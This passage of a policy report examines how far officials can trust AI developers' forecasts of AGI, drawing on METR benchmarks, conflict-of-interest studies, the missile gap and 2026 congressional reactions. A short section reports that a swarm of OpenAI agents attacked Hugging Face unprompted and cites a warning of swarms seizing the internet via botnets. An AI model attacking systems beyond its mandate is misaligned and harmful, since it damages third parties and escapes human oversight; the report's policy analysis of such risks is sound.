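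The size of the surprise is another reason for caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, as the group thinks METR's figures imply. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong, and it may have been. However, several of their new forecasts assume 1.7, though the true figure could be well below that and still fall within METR's range.

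The AI Futures Project's interests differ from a developer's. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, so he is unlikely to exaggerate to raise the value of its shares. But the group wants companies to pause or slow down, and a forecast that AGI will arrive soon makes its case more urgent.

Other forecasters also have ties to the AI industry. Many of the researchers in Grace's survey work for AI companies or depend on industry grants. OpenAI paid for one of the mathematics tests run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The RAND report thanks Kokotajlo for feedback, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text. Its authors checked the drafts and found no sign that the models' errors leaned in one direction. None of these ties shows that a forecast is slanted. The superforecasters had the fewest ties, and their median of 2081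 falls between the surveyed researchers' two medians, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

### METR's tests of public models

METR also tests models that anyone can use, so those results don't depend on an executive's word or a company's redactions. It records how long people with the relevant skills take to do a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

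Progress has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the old trend had continued from o3's release in April 2025, the best horizon would have been about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but it supports the developers on one important point, that AI got better at software faster than its earlier record suggested.

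The length of a time horizon in hours is much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

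A bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble a researcher's job. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits how companies train models, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speedup it finds since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

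Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company's staff use AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with horizons estimated from benchmark scores, this time requiring 80 percent success. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

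Naam's title goes too far. METR's tasks come with full instructions, whereas a company's real work probably depends on context that an agent lacks, so a gap between results on the two kinds of work doesn't make either measurement wrong. But because of that gap, an official shouldn't read "27 hours" as "can replace an employee for three days". OpenAI's figures also deserve some extra weight, because the company was preparing to sell shares and had little reason to make its agents look worse than they were.

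### Does AI meet Anthropic's definition?

By early December 2026, public models had some of the four properties in the definition of powerful AI that Anthropic gave the White House.

Models have Nobel-level intellect, or something close to it, in mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). In November OpenAI released an AI proof of how fast computers can multiply very large matrices, a central question in theoretical computer science (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). But the definition requires Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines. Laureates also choose which questions are worth asking, and METR's results on judgment suggest that models are still weak at this.

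It is largely true that AI can use every interface open to a person at a computer. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks in desktop programs, people completed about 72 percent, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The people tested were students who didn't know the programs well, so an experienced office worker would score higher.

**Work alone for hours, days or weeks.** Models can work alone for hours, and can do several days' worth of human work if the answer is checkable and a 50 percent failure rate is acceptable. They can't yet do weeks' worth. If METR's trend continues, their time horizon will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. Reliability is a separate problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

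Models could control laboratory equipment and robots in a simple way before Anthropic wrote the definition. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 plan experiments and run them on laboratory robots. Anthropic didn't specify how well or how independently a model must do this, so this property is weak evidence of whether the company's forecast was right.

Powerful AI in Anthropic's sense had therefore not publicly arrived, mainly because public models had not met the "most disciplines" and "weeks" parts of the definition. The companies' unreleased models are stronger and may be closer. Anthropic's forecast of "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" still has more than a year left, but the forecast in its public post, late 2026 or early 2027, has only a few months left. Even if the post proves wrong, Anthropic will have been much closer to the truth about mathematics and software than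 someone who relied on the 2047 median and expected little before the 2040s.

### Predictions that came due

Developers have made other forecasts that are already possible to score.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, July 2017 | A complete solution to adversarial examples | August 2017 | Too early |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | About right |
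| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any human | Around the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Too early for the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Too early |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI that can work out new insights | End of 2026 | Right |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |

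Musk's prediction clearly failed. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had tested succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours, and many human programmers could do better. Musk had allowed about 21 months, but even in December 2026, almost 32 months after his prediction, models still fell short of people at some kinds of work.

Amodei's forecast about code is harder to judge because he didn't say whose code he meant. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of it in three to six months. The next month, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of his company's code, and Google's said more than 30 percent of new code there came from AI. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. That may be so, but most people who heard him in March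 would have thought he meant programming in general. His forecast that AI would be writing "essentially all" code within a year was also too early, probably even for Anthropic, whose S-1 described AI's share of its code in October 2026 as "large and growing".

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an automated research intern by the following September, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

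OpenAI thus set the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met. Ten weeks later, in OpenAI's own data, agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim of success, since an intern has a supervisor and only has to manage some of the longer tasks, but an outside evaluator might have called it a partial success. The next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be a better test if OpenAI gave the criteria to an outside evaluator such as METR now.

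Altman's prediction about new insights is a clearer success because outsiders can read the proofs. Amodei's prediction about conversation has decent support from a 2025 study in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a human and an AI for five minutes. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, as the human 73 percent of the time. The hour-long conversation in Amodei's prediction would be a harder test.

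Some predictions may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. Amodei warned senators in July 2023 that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle this. Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull too far ahead for others to catch up. That prediction concerns later models, so it can't be judged yet, but it looks doubtful. Sarma and colleagues describe four companies releasing leading models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly taking the top positions on tests. One of them was xAI, which Musk announced three months after the date of the deck.

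### Errors in both directions

Developers' forecasts were too early in four of those seven cases, about right in three, and too late in none. Famous predictions aren't a fair sample, because people tend to remember the ones that were bold or badly wrong. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers tend to forecast too early.

Independent forecasters, by contrast, have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed four questions from its 2022 tournament about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7 percent chance and AI experts 24.6 percent. The largest error was on a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters expected in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved it in July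 2025. The superforecasters had allowed 13 years for something that took three, a proportionally larger error than Musk's so far. But four questions about tests are not enough to conclude that the superforecasters' date for AGI is equally wrong, since AI has improved most on tests.

People who follow AI full time have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 on the measures they had quantified was about 65 percent as fast as their AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Agents then improved faster than they expected, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

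It is also easy to judge a forecast too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) called this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. In November METR's longest figure was 27 hours. That figure came from a different set of tasks, but the forecast she had abandoned now looks good.

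Sarma and colleagues conclude that methods for forecasting AGI are still immature. The field has no body of resolved AGI forecasts for checking calibration, few tests that stay difficult for new AI models for long, and little independent checking of its most influential forecasting models. Experts at the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sarma and colleagues do find some useful evidence in computing power trends and in the regular way that AI models improve with scale. They are also encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based forecasts have all moved towards earlier dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three were watching the same new AI models come out.

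The developers' recent successes don't show that they are well calibrated either. A forecaster who is right half the time will get three forecasts in a row right one time in eight. The successes of 2026 also share a cause, rapid progress in mathematics and coding, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated successes. The forecasts covered only the following year or so, while a date for AGI also depends on whether AI can learn the kinds of judgment that METR found lacking.

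Testing calibration also takes many predictions with stated probabilities. If an executive says she is 70 percent sure of each prediction, it would take about 37 unrelated predictions, by the usual statistical standards, to tell whether she is right 70 percent of the time or only half the time. Jack Clark's forecast about an AI model that trains its own successor is one of the few from a developer that could be used in such a test, because it has both a probability and a date.

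## Experiments and market studies on advice from interested parties

Too few of the developers' forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to measure their bias directly. Researchers have measured bias in other advisers, including students who helped strangers estimate the value of jars of coins and stock analysts who made thousands of recommendations.

### Advisers who admit their interest

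Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether it helps to tell people about an adviser's conflict of interest. They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Others were advisers, who examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Cain gives the full results in a dissertation with the same title.

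| Average over six jars (true average $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Distance between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
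| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made advisers exaggerate about twice as much. Estimators moved further from the advice, but not far enough to compensate. The average suggestion rose by $4.00, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. Estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, though the drop in earnings was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

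Cain offers two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount what they say may exaggerate more to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess toward the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, and the errors were larger only because the guesses were more scattered. To address this flaw in the jar experiment, Cain describes a second one with 261 participants, in which estimators judged the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out any disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 when they did not disclose this incentive and about $255,000 when they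 had to. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure still affected payoffs much as it had with the jars.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population after showing them a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. The figure strongly influenced the students' estimates, and warning them that it came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one, made no significant difference. An official who hears "2027" from a company she distrusts may likewise expect AGI sooner than if she had heard no date.

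Later studies complicate the result. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm in some of them. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the point matters for AGI because an executive may believe her own forecast.

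Officials already know that AI companies profit from excitement about AI, so they are in much the same position as the estimators who knew about the conflict. If an executive opens her testimony by disclosing her stake in the subject, the committee has no reason to trust her forecast of when AGI will arrive any more, and she may feel freer to give an early date.

### Speakers who reveal more than theory predicts

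In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a biased speaker can convey only rough ranges. Cai and Wang (2006) tested this experimentally in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Speakers revealed more of the truth than the model predicts even in its most informative case, and listeners relied on the messages more than they should have. Average earnings were still close to its prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behavior among Taiwanese participants.

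*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews about 25 years of cheap talk experiments. As the theory predicts, people convey less information as their interests diverge, but speakers tend to simply add some amount to the truth, which makes their messages easier to correct. Similarly, if a developer always subtracts 18 months from its real forecast, an official who knows this can recover the forecast by adding 18 months. In the theoretical model, this correction would not work because the developer would anticipate it.

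Such a correction may not work for long. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two speakers address the same listener, who didn't know exactly what either of them wanted. Both speakers exaggerated, and increasingly so over time, until communication began to break down. AI companies are in a similar position when they and their competitors brief the same officials for years.

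### Analysts whose employers sold the shares

When a company goes public, an investment bank "underwrites" the offering by helping to set the price and selling the shares to investors. The bank's own analysts may later advise investors to buy those shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. It found 214 buy recommendations made within a year of the offering and compared the shares' returns with those of similar-sized companies.

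| | Analyst's bank led the offering | Another bank led it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to buy | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice, but far too little. The immediate difference of 1.7 percentage points was less than a tenth of the 18.4-point gap after a year, and could have been due to chance. Shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising for some months, which may explain part of the gap. But differences in skill between banks can't explain it, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better when they recommended other banks' offerings than when they recommended their own.

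In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004; journal version 2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined which investors discount analysts' stock recommendations. They matched more than 120,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, using trades above $50,000 to represent institutions such as pension funds and trades below $20,000 to represent individuals. Fewer than 5 percent of the recommendations were to sell, so a careful investor would have read each one as less favorable than it sounded.

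| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought, but not if the analyst's bank was an underwriter | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual trading if the analyst's bank wasn't an underwriter | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

Small investors took the advice literally and bought just as eagerly when the analyst's bank had underwritten the shares. Anyone who followed underwriters' analysts literally would have trailed the market by 17.8 percent over a year, compared with 4.5 percent for followers of other analysts. Small investors may not have known which banks were underwriters, but this doesn't fully explain their behavior, because they also didn't favor research firms that never underwrote anything, whose advice was the least inflated. Competition didn't fix the problem either, since underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about companies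 that many other analysts covered.

Officials with expert staff are probably more like the large investors, while a legislator who hears one speech about AGI and has no time to check it is probably more like the small ones.

#### Were the analysts sincere?

A bank that thinks highly of a company may be more likely to win its business, so its analysts could be too optimistic without being dishonest. The same selection effect may fill AI companies with people who expect AGI soon. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals whether the analysts' optimism came from this selection effect or from protecting their banks' relationships with clients. Of the 26 who answered, 23 chose client relationships, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had reason to prefer the innocent explanation. A poll this small only shows what people in the business suspected, but Michaely and Womack also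 cite a Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, describing a policy of not making "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tested whether analysts' optimism is sincere by comparing their stock recommendations, which small investors follow, with their earnings forecasts, which large investors follow. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both. Analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares gave more favorable recommendations than other analysts but lower earnings forecasts, and among them, those with the most favorable recommendations tended to give the lowest forecasts. A low forecast also pleases the client, because the company can then beat it. Among analysts without such ties, those with more optimistic recommendations also tended to give more optimistic forecasts.

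In *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007) studied 50 cases, drawn from a legal settlement, in which analysts' public statements differed from their private beliefs. While the misleading advice was in circulation, small trades were mostly purchases and large trades mostly sales.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s the US Air Force told the government how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have. High numbers strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles of its own. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Air Force's chief of staff told a Senate committee in 1956 that the Soviet Union had more M-4 heavy bombers than the United States had bombers, presumably meaning comparable ones. The government sped up production of the B-52, then found that the estimates were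 exaggerated. By August 1960 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 135 heavy bombers and tankers in total.

The record of the missile gap is more precise. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a top-secret estimate from August 1960, gives the agencies' forecasts for 1963, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives their forecasts for 1961.

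| Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Later US estimate | 4, apart from any at the test range | 205 to 235 a year later |

The agencies admitted in 1960 that they had too little direct evidence, so they reasoned partly from what Soviet leaders would want. The Air Force thought those leaders would seek clear military superiority, and may have sincerely believed it. All the agencies agreed that they could not positively identify an operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief argued that failing to find such sites was evidence too, and that dismissing this kind of evidence led to unrealistically high estimates.

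Weapons and Warfare reports that President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he kept them secret and couldn't convince his critics. The writer John Gresham credits the CORONA spy satellites and other new sources with making the estimates credible. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50 and predicting 250 by mid-1963. The figure of four comes from a later estimate, also published by the State Department, which found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first long-range ballistic missile at only one complex.

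The Air Force's interests explain only part of the error. An official who used the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 instead of the Air Force's would still have been wrong by 146 launchers, rather than 196. Averaging the rival services' forecasts wouldn't have fixed the error either, because those of the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, were also far too high. Interests may have mattered more in longer-range forecasts. The Air Force's forecast was a third higher than the CIA's for mid-1961 and 75 percent higher for mid-1963. Even the Army and Navy's forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was probably too high, since the growing Soviet force had reached only 205 to 235 a year later.

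### Applying the findings to AGI

These studies give officials good reason to expect that interested advisers will exaggerate and that listeners will correct for it too little. They don't show how many years to add to a developer's forecast. A shortfall of 18 percentage points in a share's return can't be converted into years until AGI, and the students with the coin jars knew roughly the right answer, whereas no developer knows even roughly when AGI will arrive.

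Michaely and Womack could measure bias because every recommendation could be checked within a year, and the same banks also advised on offerings in which they had less at stake. AGI, by contrast, will arrive at most once, and since people define it differently, they may still disagree afterward about whose forecast was right.

The comparison of analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts is easier to apply to AGI developers, because it doesn't require waiting for AGI. It requires two statements from the same company that should agree but reach different audiences. For instance, a company might tell a government to expect AGI by 2029 while its confidential plans for 2030 assume that customers will still need most of their office staff. Officials would then have reason to doubt the 2029 date, but only if they could see the plans.

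Malmendier and Shanthikumar also looked at analysts' forecasts of long-term growth, which are often vague and hard to verify, and found no significant difference between underwriters' analysts and others. This suggests that forecasts nobody can check soon are not necessarily the most distorted. But investors seem to have ignored the underwriters' long-term forecasts, so there may have been little to gain by slanting them. Governments and investors do pay attention to AGI forecasts, so developers may have more to gain by slanting those.

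A satellite could photograph a launch site, and the agencies largely agreed on what they were counting. The nearest equivalent for AI is letting outside evaluators such as METR examine unreleased models. That could correct false beliefs about what the models can do now, but the 1961 photographs couldn't show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build next. The agencies' new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and they declined to give a number for any later date.

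## How officials have discounted developers' forecasts, and how they could

No study can establish how many years an official should add to a developer's forecast, so officials have had to use their own judgment. Between 2024 and 2026, American officials discounted forecasts both too little and too much. They also attacked companies' motives, tone or policy proposals instead of assessing whether their forecasts were right.

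### A commission calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

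The commission's report runs to 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending the program. It offers no evidence that China had its own program. Its definition of AGI covers both AI that is "as good as" people in every cognitive domain and AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, and those two could arrive years apart. It also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. These mistakes don't make the recommendation wrong, but they suggest that few people who knew the technology had checked the draft.

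China's 2017 plan covered AI in general and aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. China could still have had a secret program, or changed its mind after 2017. But the commission was proposing a crash program and needed some evidence that China had one, so it should have discounted the claim more. The intelligence officials who heard a similar claim from Altman in 2017 had at least asked for evidence and looked for it themselves.

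### A White House adviser looks at the trend

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's term. He disliked the label "AGI" but thought it would fit the systems he expected. His forecast was about as early as Altman's and Anthropic's that winter. Buchanan knew that people would suspect corporate hype, but said he had seen trend lines that looked very clear while in government, where he was "decidedly not in a corporate position".

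This is close to the right way to handle a developer's forecast. Buchanan had no shares to sell, and he cited evidence that other people could examine. That evidence was not fully independent, because companies published many of the results that made up the trend, but anyone could try the released models, and a government institute had tested some of them before release. Buchanan was not entirely disinterested either, because he had helped design the export controls on chips for China, which are easier to justify if AGI is near.

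### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. The accusation followed an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark about his fears of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

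In a statement the following week, Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported a California law, SB 53, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and it applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold addresses the complaint about startups fairly well, but it doesn't fully address the charge of capture, since Anthropic already published a safety policy and had to change very little to comply.

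Even if Sacks was right about Anthropic's motive, he had explained why the company might exaggerate but had not shown that it did. He had made a better argument two months earlier, when he said that predictions of a rapid takeoff looked wrong because the leading companies' models were converging on similar levels of performance. That claim was about AI rather than Anthropic's motive, and others could check it against test results.

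### The warnings of September 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed.

On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before adjourning (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company wanted common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, prompt written notice when a model got around security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. It also endorsed a bill to require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

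Three days later, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

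He proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said he did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman and Musk soon agreed with him, and noted that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centers. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones. By September 15 Altman was saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*.

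None of them gave a date for AGI. But Amodei's warning had a deadline, between March and September 2027, and came with requests, so officials' response shows how they treat such forecasts.

#### Officials who dismissed the warnings

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated and said the companies could "self-police". Johnson argued that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. That may be a good reason to oppose a moratorium, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not proposed, but it is irrelevant to how dangerous the models are. Both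 men discounted the warnings too much, since neither offered evidence about what AI could do.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complained of "what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". He thought the companies wanted the government to lock in their dominance and keep out new competitors. Two other Republican senators expressed similar suspicions in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Rick Scott said that companies had often asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida, which he took to mean they didn't want competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the developers were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

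Their suspicions were reasonable, and some of the industry's critics on the left shared them. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the companies' rapid spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. A developer struggling to pay for its next model would welcome an agreement that slowed its competitors. But the developers did not all want the same rules. According to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in Cruz's own committee, while Anthropic feared that those talks would let the industry police itself.

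Cruz had good reason to scrutinize any bill the companies favored. But his remark is a poor reason to discount Amodei's forecast, because a company can seek an unfair advantage by pointing to a real danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, handles the same suspicion better. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

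Scott also told Raw Story that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill their families. He is at least addressing what the executives believe, by comparing their words with their conduct. But an executive may sincerely believe the technology is that dangerous and still build it, expecting competitors to build it anyway.

#### Officials who took them seriously

Some lawmakers were alarmed because the makers of the technology were, and *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from that reaction. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026), by former congressman Brad Carson, similarly urged Congress to listen to developers before it was too late. The reasoning is that developers would normally reassure people, so a warning from them deserves extra weight. Officials who stop there discount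 the warnings too little, because some of the requested rules could help the companies that asked for them. Carson also had a tie to a developer, as Anthropic had given $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group he helps lead.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, took two steps that didn't depend on whether he trusted Amodei. He opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The attack had already happened, and Congress can demand records of it. He also promoted a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Such tests should show whether developers are exaggerating and give the government evidence that doesn't depend on them.

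### The complaints that October

*Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early October the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected to "alarmism without solutions". The complaint didn't fit the two most prominent warnings, since Amodei and OpenAI had both published lists of proposals. A lack of solutions also wouldn't show that the danger wasn't real. Bessent's reply to executives who wanted regulation was sharper: "Well, then they should slow down." He was asking them to act on their warnings at their own expense, which is a fair test of whether they believe them, though it is expensive for a company to slow down alone.

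Bessent's actions suggest that he took the danger more seriously than his remarks implied. He had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, and the administration planned to propose a system for warning China of serious AI incidents.

Members of Congress mostly objected to how the executives talked. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Senator John Curtis told Curi that the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI to the public. Representative Ro Khanna said that billionaires could not be trusted with decisions about safety. None of these criticisms concerned whether the forecasts were accurate. Alarming people may be bad politics, but it doesn't make a forecast less likely to be true.

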